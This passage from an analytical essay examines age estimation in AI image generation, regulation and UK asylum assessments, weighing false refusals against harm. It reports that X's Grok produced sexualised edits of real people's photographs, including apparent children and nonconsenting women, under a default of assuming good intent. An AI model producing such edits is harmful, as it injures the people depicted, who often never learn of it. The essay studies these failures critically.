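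To establish that f is 0.5%, give or take 0.1 percentage points, researchers would need about 19,000 images known to show no minors, nearly as many as CCDH's whole sample. Having people review the 200 images that the classifier flagged is much easier. Reviewers will disagree about some of them, but they can quickly remove the obvious adults.

### Gemini as a judge of age

Bouchaud does not report how often Gemini judges adults to be 18 or younger, or minors to be older. Gemini flagged 2% of the images in total, so it cannot have wrongly flagged more than that, but a large share of its flags could still be wrong. If Gemini wrongly flagged 1% of the images of adults, about half of the 400 flagged images would show adults. At the 2.6% rate that OpenAI measured for its Sora classifier, 20,000 images of adults would produce 520 false alarms, more than the 400 images that Gemini flagged.

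Errors in the other direction could be just as large. About 13,900 of the 20,000 images showed women, and since their median apparent age was 22.5, Gemini placed nearly 7,000 of them below that age. Subtracting the 400 flagged images leaves at least 6,500 images of women whom Gemini judged to be between 18 and about 22. If 6% of those women were under 18, Gemini missed about 390 minors, roughly as many as it flagged. NIST's results for specialised age estimators make an error of that size plausible.

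A general-purpose model can therefore help find images for people to examine, but its unreviewed count is a poor estimate of how many minors appear. Before relying on its age judgments, researchers would need to test it on photographs of people with known ages and report the results separately for each year of age from about 13 to 25. They should also test it on pictures like those in the audit, since Grok may make a face look older or younger when it alters the clothing or pose.

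Such models are more reliable on questions that don't depend on a year or two of age. Conger and colleagues used one model to find women in 525,000 of Grok's images and another to find sexual content, then checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the account's posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. That is lower than CCDH's 65%, which also includes men and children. Both shares are so large that a false alarm rate of 0.5% would barely change them.

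### What the counts can support

Even if half of CCDH's 101 images showed adults, and CCDH missed no minors, the estimate would still be about 11,700 sexualised images of apparent children, with a sampling interval starting at about 8,500. Bouchaud also found images of children who appeared to be under five, and age estimates could not plausibly be wrong by enough for them to be adults.

The audits are much less informative about how many children the images show. Bouchaud traced several requests to a single post by a teenager, so 23,000 images could involve far fewer than 23,000 children. The audits also cannot establish anyone's true age, so both counts would miss a 17-year-old who looks 22 and might include a 19-year-old who looks 16. This matters for altered photographs because the law on real people depends on true age.

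Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok", according to The Washington Post's *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*. Neither audit directly contradicts this, because both counted children in swimwear or other revealing clothing as well as any who were naked. For the same reason, his denial doesn't rebut their findings. Of the sexualised images of children that CCDH identified, 29% were still on X on 15 January, after the company had announced its new limits.

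### Where the investigations stand

Ofcom, the British regulator, opened its case on 12 January. Three days later it welcomed X's new measures but kept investigating (Ofcom, 2026). According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom decided in February that xAI itself was outside its jurisdiction, and its researchers then planned to test X and Grok from their own accounts in February and March.

On 14 October, Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. It reports in *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) that it had found that accounts not verified as belonging to adults could, in certain circumstances, access pornography behind X's age gates. X fixed this, and Ofcom set aside its questions about children's access without making a finding. Ofcom has not issued a provisional decision against X, but has promised another update before the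 end of 2026. If it finds a breach, it can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

The narrower case may depend less on age estimates than the audits do. The illegal content in question includes both child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent. A picture showing a woman undressed can be unlawful if she never agreed to it, whether she is 17 or 19, though her age would affect which offence applies.

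The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced a separate investigation on 26 January. The investigation covers whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service, including by sending the Commission a risk report before launch. It was still open in early December, when a new EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect. Vergnolle doubts that more rules will help if the EU does not enforce the ones it already has.

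Other authorities also acted. France opened an investigation on 2 January, and Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok ten days later. On 16 January, California's attorney general, who had also begun an investigation, ordered xAI to stop creating and distributing such images (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026). In February, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) opened an inquiry into X's use of personal data, including children's, in creating and publishing the images.

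Vergnolle's study of X's risk reports suggests one reason the company was unprepared. None of the three annual reports assessed Grok as a risk, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The reports' sections on protecting minors dealt mostly with age assurance and minors' access to the platform. Checking users' ages doesn't establish the ages of the people in the photographs they upload, so Grok would still have to judge those.

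## How the cases weigh false refusals against harm

In all these cases, someone has to decide how to treat a person who looks as if they could be 16 or 22, but the mistakes cause different harms to different people. The table below omits NIST, which publishes error rates but makes no decisions about the people in its photographs. It adds the UK's asylum system, where immigration officers may start consulting software age estimates in 2027, according to the Home Office's *Facial age estimation* (2026).

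| Case | Whose age | Harm from a false acceptance | Harm from a false rejection | Default when unsure | Remedy for a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's reviewers (2022) | Person in a sexual image | Nobody outside the company looks for an abused child | An adult's private picture goes to a clearinghouse, and investigators have less time for children | Adult | Internal audit; investigators can also clear an adult |
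| Australia's under-16 rule | Social media user | A child keeps an account | A user aged 16 or over loses an account or hands over more data | Further check | Another form of proof, not only a government document |
| New York's rules | Social media user | A minor gets a personalised feed | An adult loses that feed and some night-time notifications | Adult, but only if every check is inconclusive | Another check or an appeal |
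| Meta settlement | Social media user | A teenager gets an adult account | An adult faces a two-hour daily limit and a night-time block | Teenager, if no check has assessed the user within 14 days | Appeal, with no fixed deadline |
| ChatGPT's image editor (March 2025) | Person in an uploaded photograph | Someone alters a real child's picture | An adult cannot edit a picture | Child | Little beyond trying again |
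| Grok on X (December 2025) | Person in someone else's photograph | A sexualised picture of a child appears in public | A user does not get a picture | Adult ("assume good intent") | Removal after publication |
| UK asylum system | Person who claims to be a child | A child lives among adults | An adult lives among children | Child | Social workers' assessment or judicial review |

When an age gate turns away an adult, that person knows and can complain. With generated or edited pictures, wrongly refusing a request and wrongly granting it usually hurt different people. The user who asked for an edit notices a refusal, while the girl in the photograph may never learn that anyone altered it. Complaints are therefore a poor guide to a generator's mistakes, since a developer that loosens its rules until users stop complaining will hear little from the people in the pictures.

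### One face, three decisions

When a face has a one-in-four chance of belonging to a minor, the right response depends on how bad a false acceptance would be (A) and how bad a false rejection would be (R). The ratios below are invented.

| Situation | A compared with R | What the cost rule recommends | Decision at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual edit of the person's photograph | 1,000 times | Refuse if the chance of a minor is above 0.1% | Refuse |
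| Age gate with a reliable second check costing a fifth of R | 20 times | Ask for the second check between 1% and 80% | Ask |
| Brightening the sky in a holiday photograph | Zero | Never refuse because of age | Make the edit |

In the holiday example, the age estimate is irrelevant because brightening the sky does a child no harm. Even certainty that the person is 12 would not justify a refusal.

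The age estimate can also be irrelevant when someone asks for a sexual edit of a stranger's photograph. Refusing does the stranger no harm, whatever her age, because an adult who never agreed to the picture is a victim too. X adopted roughly this position in January 2026, when it stopped the Grok account from making revealing edits of real people of any age. Age matters again if an adult wants a sexual edit of her own picture. A refusal does deprive her of something, but since she is the one asking, the service could let her prove her age and show that the picture is of her.

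German law already requires stricter age checks for more harmful material. Lueks and colleagues explain that providers may offer hardcore pornography only to closed groups of users whom they have reliably identified. For material unsuitable for under-16s, a provider can use lighter measures, such as showing it late at night or labelling it for filter software. Under European data protection guidance, too, checking documents for every online service would usually be disproportionate where the risk is low.

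### What a challenge age implies about costs

Operators rarely publish how they weigh refusing an adult against admitting a minor, but their choice of challenge age implies a weighting. Suppose 1,050 people try to enter an adults-only website, and 50 of them are minors. The figures in the table are invented, and the fractions are averages over many groups of this size.

| Challenge age | Minors accepted, of 50 | Adults rejected, of 1,000 | Extra adults rejected for each extra minor stopped |
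|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 7.5 | 120 | – |
| 25 | 4.0 | 150 | 8.6 |
| 28 | 1.5 | 210 | 24 |
| 31 | 0.5 | 290 | 80 |

Moving from 23 to 25 stops 3.5 more minors and rejects 30 more adults. That reduces the total harm only if

3.5 × A > 30 × R, or A / R > 30 / 3.5 ≈ 8.6.

An operator that chooses a challenge age of 25 over the lower one therefore treats one false acceptance as at least 8.6 times as bad as one false rejection. If it also decides against 28, it treats a false acceptance as at most 24 times as bad.

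The implied ratio depends on who uses the site. With 10 minors instead of 50 and the same error rates, raising the challenge age from 23 to 25 stops only 0.7 more minors and still rejects 30 more adults, which implies a ratio of at least 43. An operator that copies another site's challenge age may therefore adopt a ratio that its own managers would not defend.

A legal limit on false acceptances alone implies that the acceptable ratio of adults refused to minors stopped is unlimited above the limit and zero below it. In New York, a platform that accepts 16% of 17-year-olds has to get down to 15%, however many adults it rejects as a result. A platform that already accepts only 14% gets no legal credit for stopping one more minor, even if doing so would inconvenience nobody. Few people weigh the two harms this way, though a limit is easier to enforce than a ratio.

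An implied ratio shows what an operator values only if the operator knew the error rates. An operator that kept a vendor's default setting may have no view on how to weigh false refusals against harm, but once someone publishes the rates, keeping that setting becomes a choice.

### The asylum system, where looking young brings protection

Treating someone of uncertain age as a minor restricts their access at an age gate but gives them protections in the asylum system. *Classified Before Heard* (Jha, 2026) lists the protections that a young person loses if officials classify them as an adult, including the local authority's duty to house them and the presence of a responsible adult at interviews. They may also face detention. Adults therefore have a reason to seem younger, and the cautious decision is to place a person of uncertain age with children rather than exclude them.

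That caution carries a risk that most age gates do not, because children can suffer from mistakes in either direction. An adult whom officials take for a child may live or study alongside children, and a child they take for an adult may have to share a bedroom with adult strangers.

Under the present rules, officers treat someone who claims to be a child as an adult only if two of them independently conclude that the person's appearance and demeanour "very strongly suggest" an age significantly over 18. Otherwise, the person goes to a local authority as a child, and social workers may assess their age more fully. Under the plan, an officer who doubted someone's claimed age could also consult a software estimate. The Home Office says officers would still make every decision. Its guide discusses challenge ages but does not choose one.

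The software is not yet in use at the border. The Home Office hired Cognitec, a German company, in May 2026 and is running tests throughout the year. It has commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to review the results. Human Rights Watch's *The UK's Discriminatory AI Experiment on Child Refugees* (2026) calls on the government to scrap the plan. In October, Foxglove's *Email Shabana Mahmood* said that the home secretary was refusing to publish the official impact assessments.

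#### How often officials get it wrong now

The Home Office's *How many people have their age assessed?* (2026) gives the first official figures on overturned decisions. In the second half of 2025, officials judged 1,885 people to be adults at their first assessment. By April 2026, later assessors had found 326 of them (17%) to be children, and another 377 were waiting for a decision.

The true error rate is uncertain because only 949 of the 1,885 had a second assessment. At least 57% of those reassessed, excluding pending cases, turned out to be children. People who seek a second assessment are probably more likely than the rest to be children, so 57% is too high for the whole group. But 17% is probably too low, since some of the pending cases will involve children and some children never found anyone to help them challenge the decision.

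Other counts also show frequent mistakes, though they too cover only people whose cases reached a council. Dorling's *First-ever Home Office data reveals hundreds of child refugees wrongly treated* reports figures for 2025 from 85 local authorities, which found that at least 755 of the 1,454 young people whose ages they decided after the Home Office had sent them to adult accommodation or detention were children. Jha cites an official inspection of decisions from 2023–24, in which councils later found that 22 of 29 people whom the Home Office had treated as adults were children.

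These figures fit badly with the stated policy of giving people the benefit of the doubt. If 17% of the people judged to be adults are children, a cut-off based on the harm of each error would have to be above 17% to allow those decisions. A cut-off that high treats housing a child with adults as less than 4.8 times as bad as housing an adult with children. The officers presumably didn't intend this, since they thought each person was clearly an adult. But ministers who keep the procedure unchanged after seeing the figures are accepting something close to that ratio.

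Some people who claim to be children are adults. Of the 6,420 people whose ages officials first assessed in the year to March 2026, 43% were adults according to the latest decision. The chief inspector also said that having no initial check might encourage people to misstate their age, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Home Office should engage and communicate better with local authorities*.

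#### Whether software would help

The best argument for the software is that officers judge age poorly without it. Loughborough University's *UK Home Office to use AI age estimation on asylum seekers* cites research in which people misjudged the ages of unfamiliar faces by about eight years on average, compared with less than three for leading algorithms. The gap is probably smaller for young people, because the students Ganel and colleagues tested misjudged young adults' ages by only about 4.4 years.

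The evidence on the software is not encouraging either. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism organisation, obtained an internal Home Office report from April 2025 on seven algorithms. Even the best of them, which may or may not be Cognitec's, estimated 17-year-olds to be over 18 on average. For girls from sub-Saharan Africa, it was wrong by 4.6 years on average, and sub-Saharan Africans were the largest group whose ages officials assessed that year. (The leaked report calls a child classified as an adult a "false reject", the reverse of the usage at age gates, because here the person wants officials to accept them as a child.)

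Lighthouse Reports also analysed NIST's results for Cognitec's algorithm. At a cut-off of 18, the algorithm classified more than a third of 16-year-olds as adults in the office photographs and more than two-thirds in the border photographs. Pictures taken soon after a sea crossing may be more like the border photographs. The leaked report describes photographs from first encounters as "routinely worse" than later ones of the same people.

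An estimate of 18 or over would give an officer little evidence that a person is an adult. Suppose 57% of the people whose age is in doubt are children, roughly the share in the official figures, and the software puts two-thirds of the children and 95% of the adults at 18 or over. An estimate of 18 or over then lowers the chance that the person is a child only from 57% to 48%. The 95% is invented, and the two-thirds is the rate for 16-year-olds, applied to all the children for simplicity. A higher challenge age would make a result of "adult" more informative but also less common. Dorling recommends judging people to be adults only if they seem to be over 25, which was Home Office policy from 2019 to 2021.

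A useful trial would compare the decisions of officers who see the estimate with those of officers who do not, using people whose ages later become known from reliable evidence. The estimate's average error in years does not measure whether it improves those decisions.

### One threshold, or one for each group

A single threshold treats people equally only if the software is equally accurate for them. In NIST's tests, Cognitec's algorithm classified more than half of 16-year-old West Africans as adults at a cut-off of 18, but less than a quarter of Eastern Europeans of the same age. A higher challenge age helps children in both groups, but it also widens the relative gap between the groups' error rates. Lighthouse Reports found that the gap grew from more than twofold to more than tenfold at a challenge age of 24. People who favour separate thresholds can reasonably argue that a West African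 child is entitled to the same chance of protection as a Polish child.

The widening ratio is less alarming than it sounds. If the two groups' error rates fell from 55% and 22% to 5% and 0.5% (invented figures), the ratio would rise from 2.5 to 10, but the gap would shrink from 33 percentage points to 4.5. Far fewer children in both groups would be misclassified, though most of those still misclassified would be in the group with the higher error rate.

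Separate thresholds work well if the software consistently overestimates one group's ages, because a higher challenge age for that group cancels the bias. They work less well if the software's estimates are only less precise for one group. Suppose estimates for two groups are right on average, but the standard deviation is 3 years for one and 5 for the other. To accept only 0.6% of people aged 17 and a half, the operator needs a challenge age of 25 for the first group and 30 for the second. This protects minors in both groups equally, but it sends 84% of the second group's 25-year-olds to a further check, compared with half of the first group's.

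The strongest practical argument for a single threshold is that the operator would otherwise have to assign every user to a group. An age gate that asked users for their ethnic origin would collect more sensitive information than their age. Software that guessed ethnic origin from the face would add a second uncertain estimate to the age estimate. Groups based on region of birth would also be crude, and even well-chosen thresholds could become wrong with the next software update, as Neurotechnology's results showed.

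Keeping a single threshold does not remove the legal risk. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, notes that equality law may apply when age estimation works less well for certain groups.

For an ordinary age gate, the better choice is usually a single threshold that protects minors in the group the software judges least accurately, with an easy second check for the extra adults it stops. This approach is harder to apply to asylum cases, where the second check can take weeks and may leave an adult living with children during that time. Officials could decline to use the software for groups it judges badly, but they would then rely on the unaided judgments that produced the current errors.

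### Automatic refusal or a graded response

Automatic refusal is fast and consistent, and does not require anyone to look at a user's private photographs. It may also be the only practical choice at scale. Grok's account posted about 4.4 million images in nine days, and having a person review each one for ten seconds would have taken about 12,000 hours. Human review might not have been more accurate either, since people are not reliably better than software at judging ages near 18.

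A graded response lets an operator reserve the heaviest consequences for the clearest cases. For example, OpenAI moved from refusing to animate apparent minors to applying tighter limits. The Helen Bamber Foundation describes a similar approach in an interim policy on prosecutions in the asylum system. If officers thought someone was significantly over 18 but under 25, the person was supposed to have a further age assessment before any decision to prosecute them as an adult. The policy therefore required more certainty to charge someone than to place them in adult accommodation.

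Sending a case to a person helps most when that person has information the software lacks. Social workers can spend weeks on an assessment and ask about someone's schooling and family history. An immigration officer who has the software's estimate and looks at the same face has much less to add, and may defer to the estimate. This tendency is known as automation bias, and Lighthouse Reports' *Asylum by Algorithm* quotes Anna Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch calling it "well-established". Jha adds that the government keeps the tool outside most of the rules for high-risk AI by describing it as merely assistive.

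The Home Office says that estimates will let officers test their judgment. Officers would need to record that judgment before seeing the estimate. A stricter rule would let an estimate change a decision only from "adult" to "child". No child would then lose protection because of an overestimate, even if officers trusted the software too much, but more adults would be placed among children. Whether the stricter rule is worthwhile depends partly on how closely staff supervise doubtful cases while social workers assess them.

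Automatic refusal is right when someone requests a sexual edit of another person's photograph, because human review would delay the decision and show the picture to one more person, with little benefit to anyone. Automatic refusal is much harder to justify when a wrong decision would take away someone's account or home and they could supply better evidence of their age.

### Precaution without limit, or a cap on false rejections

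The argument against capping false rejections is that the harms are not comparable. Nobody can fully withdraw a sexual picture of a child once it has spread, while an adult who cannot edit a photograph has lost very little. A platform that had reached its cap could also use it as an excuse for not stopping more minors, even though better software would have let it stop them.

The argument for capping false refusals is that a limit on false acceptances alone, as in New York's rules and the Meta settlement, lets a company reject any number of adults. The adults it rejects are mostly a few years over 18, and there are probably too few of them for the loss of their goodwill to affect its income much.

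Asylum is the clearest case against unlimited precaution, because nearly eliminating either error exposes more children to the other. If officials accepted every claim to be a child, no child would live among adults by mistake, but some adults would live among children. A cap on false refusals would make no sense for sexual edits of a stranger's photograph, since refusing them harms nobody with a legitimate interest.

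A cap on false refusals is most useful for age gates, provided it applies to the final result and not to the first estimate. At a challenge age of 25, Idemia's algorithm would send 90% of 20-year-olds to a further check, which would exceed any reasonable cap on first estimates. If, for illustration, 85% of them passed that check, only 13.5% of all 20-year-olds would be refused. An illustrative cap of 15% for that age would allow this system and rule out one without a workable second check. The cap should apply to young adults separately, because a cap for all adults could hide high refusal rates at 18, 19 and 20.

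If no available system meets the limits on both errors, a regulator has to relax one limit or forbid the service from relying on age checks at all. That is uncomfortable, but the regulator would be choosing the ratio between the errors openly. If only one error is limited, the companies choose how much of the other to allow, and outsiders may never see the figures.

### What evaluations measure and omit

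Applying a cap of this kind requires results that few evaluations report. In their September 2026 review of 85 publications on children's age assurance, Ma and colleagues found that 61% discussed problems with rights and access, 54% with privacy, and only 29% with accuracy, error and fairness. Because the last category groups several topics, the figure doesn't show how many publications reported errors separately for each subgroup.

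In their review, Ma and colleagues also tried to trace each of the 251 age assurance processes they identified from the evidence to the decision. The publications described every step for only 63% of the processes, and the step they most often omitted was the decision. One study, for example, predicted smartphone users' ages from their zoom gestures without describing how the predictions would be used. When a publication omits the decision, readers can learn how inaccurate the estimates were, but not whom the errors helped or harmed.

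Ma and colleagues also found an "accountability gap". The publications described what platforms, vendors and regulators do, but rarely who is responsible when a system wrongly excludes a child or how the child can challenge the result. Only seven of the 85 publications included qualitative research, which is the most likely to record what such an exclusion is like.

These counts measure what researchers wrote about, not how good their evidence was. A language model extracted the information, but two researchers checked all 1,445 entries between them and the team corrected only 47. The review left out clinical and forensic age assessments, so it probably missed much of the research on asylum seekers.

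Official criteria can have a similar gap. Lueks and colleagues describe five that the European Commission uses to judge methods: accuracy, reliability, robustness, non-intrusiveness and non-discrimination. A method could do well on all five while the platform took months to answer an appeal.

An invented example shows why partial results mislead. A platform checks 1,000 adults aged 18 to 20 and sends 600 of them to a second check. Of those, 100 give up without taking it, 425 pass and 75 fail. Twenty of the 75 appeal, and 15 win. The number that matters is the 160 adults still shut out at the end. Of these, 155 never appealed, including the 100 who never took the second check. Testing the estimator alone would greatly overstate the problem, with a false rejection rate of 60%, while counting only successful appeals would greatly understate it, with 15 confirmed mistakes.

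The new asylum statistics come closer to measuring the whole system's results, because they track people from their first decision to their latest. But they exclude judicial reviews, on which the Home Office says it currently has no data. Judicial review is the only way to challenge an age decision in court. The Asylum Information Database notes that Parliament passed a right of appeal in 2022, but the government has not brought it into force.

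Overturned decisions can improve later ones only if the people in charge treat them as evidence. GMIAU, an immigration advice charity in Manchester, quotes the inspection's finding that senior Home Office managers "did not accept that there was any learning to take" from cases where officers had judged people to be adults and councils then found they were children.
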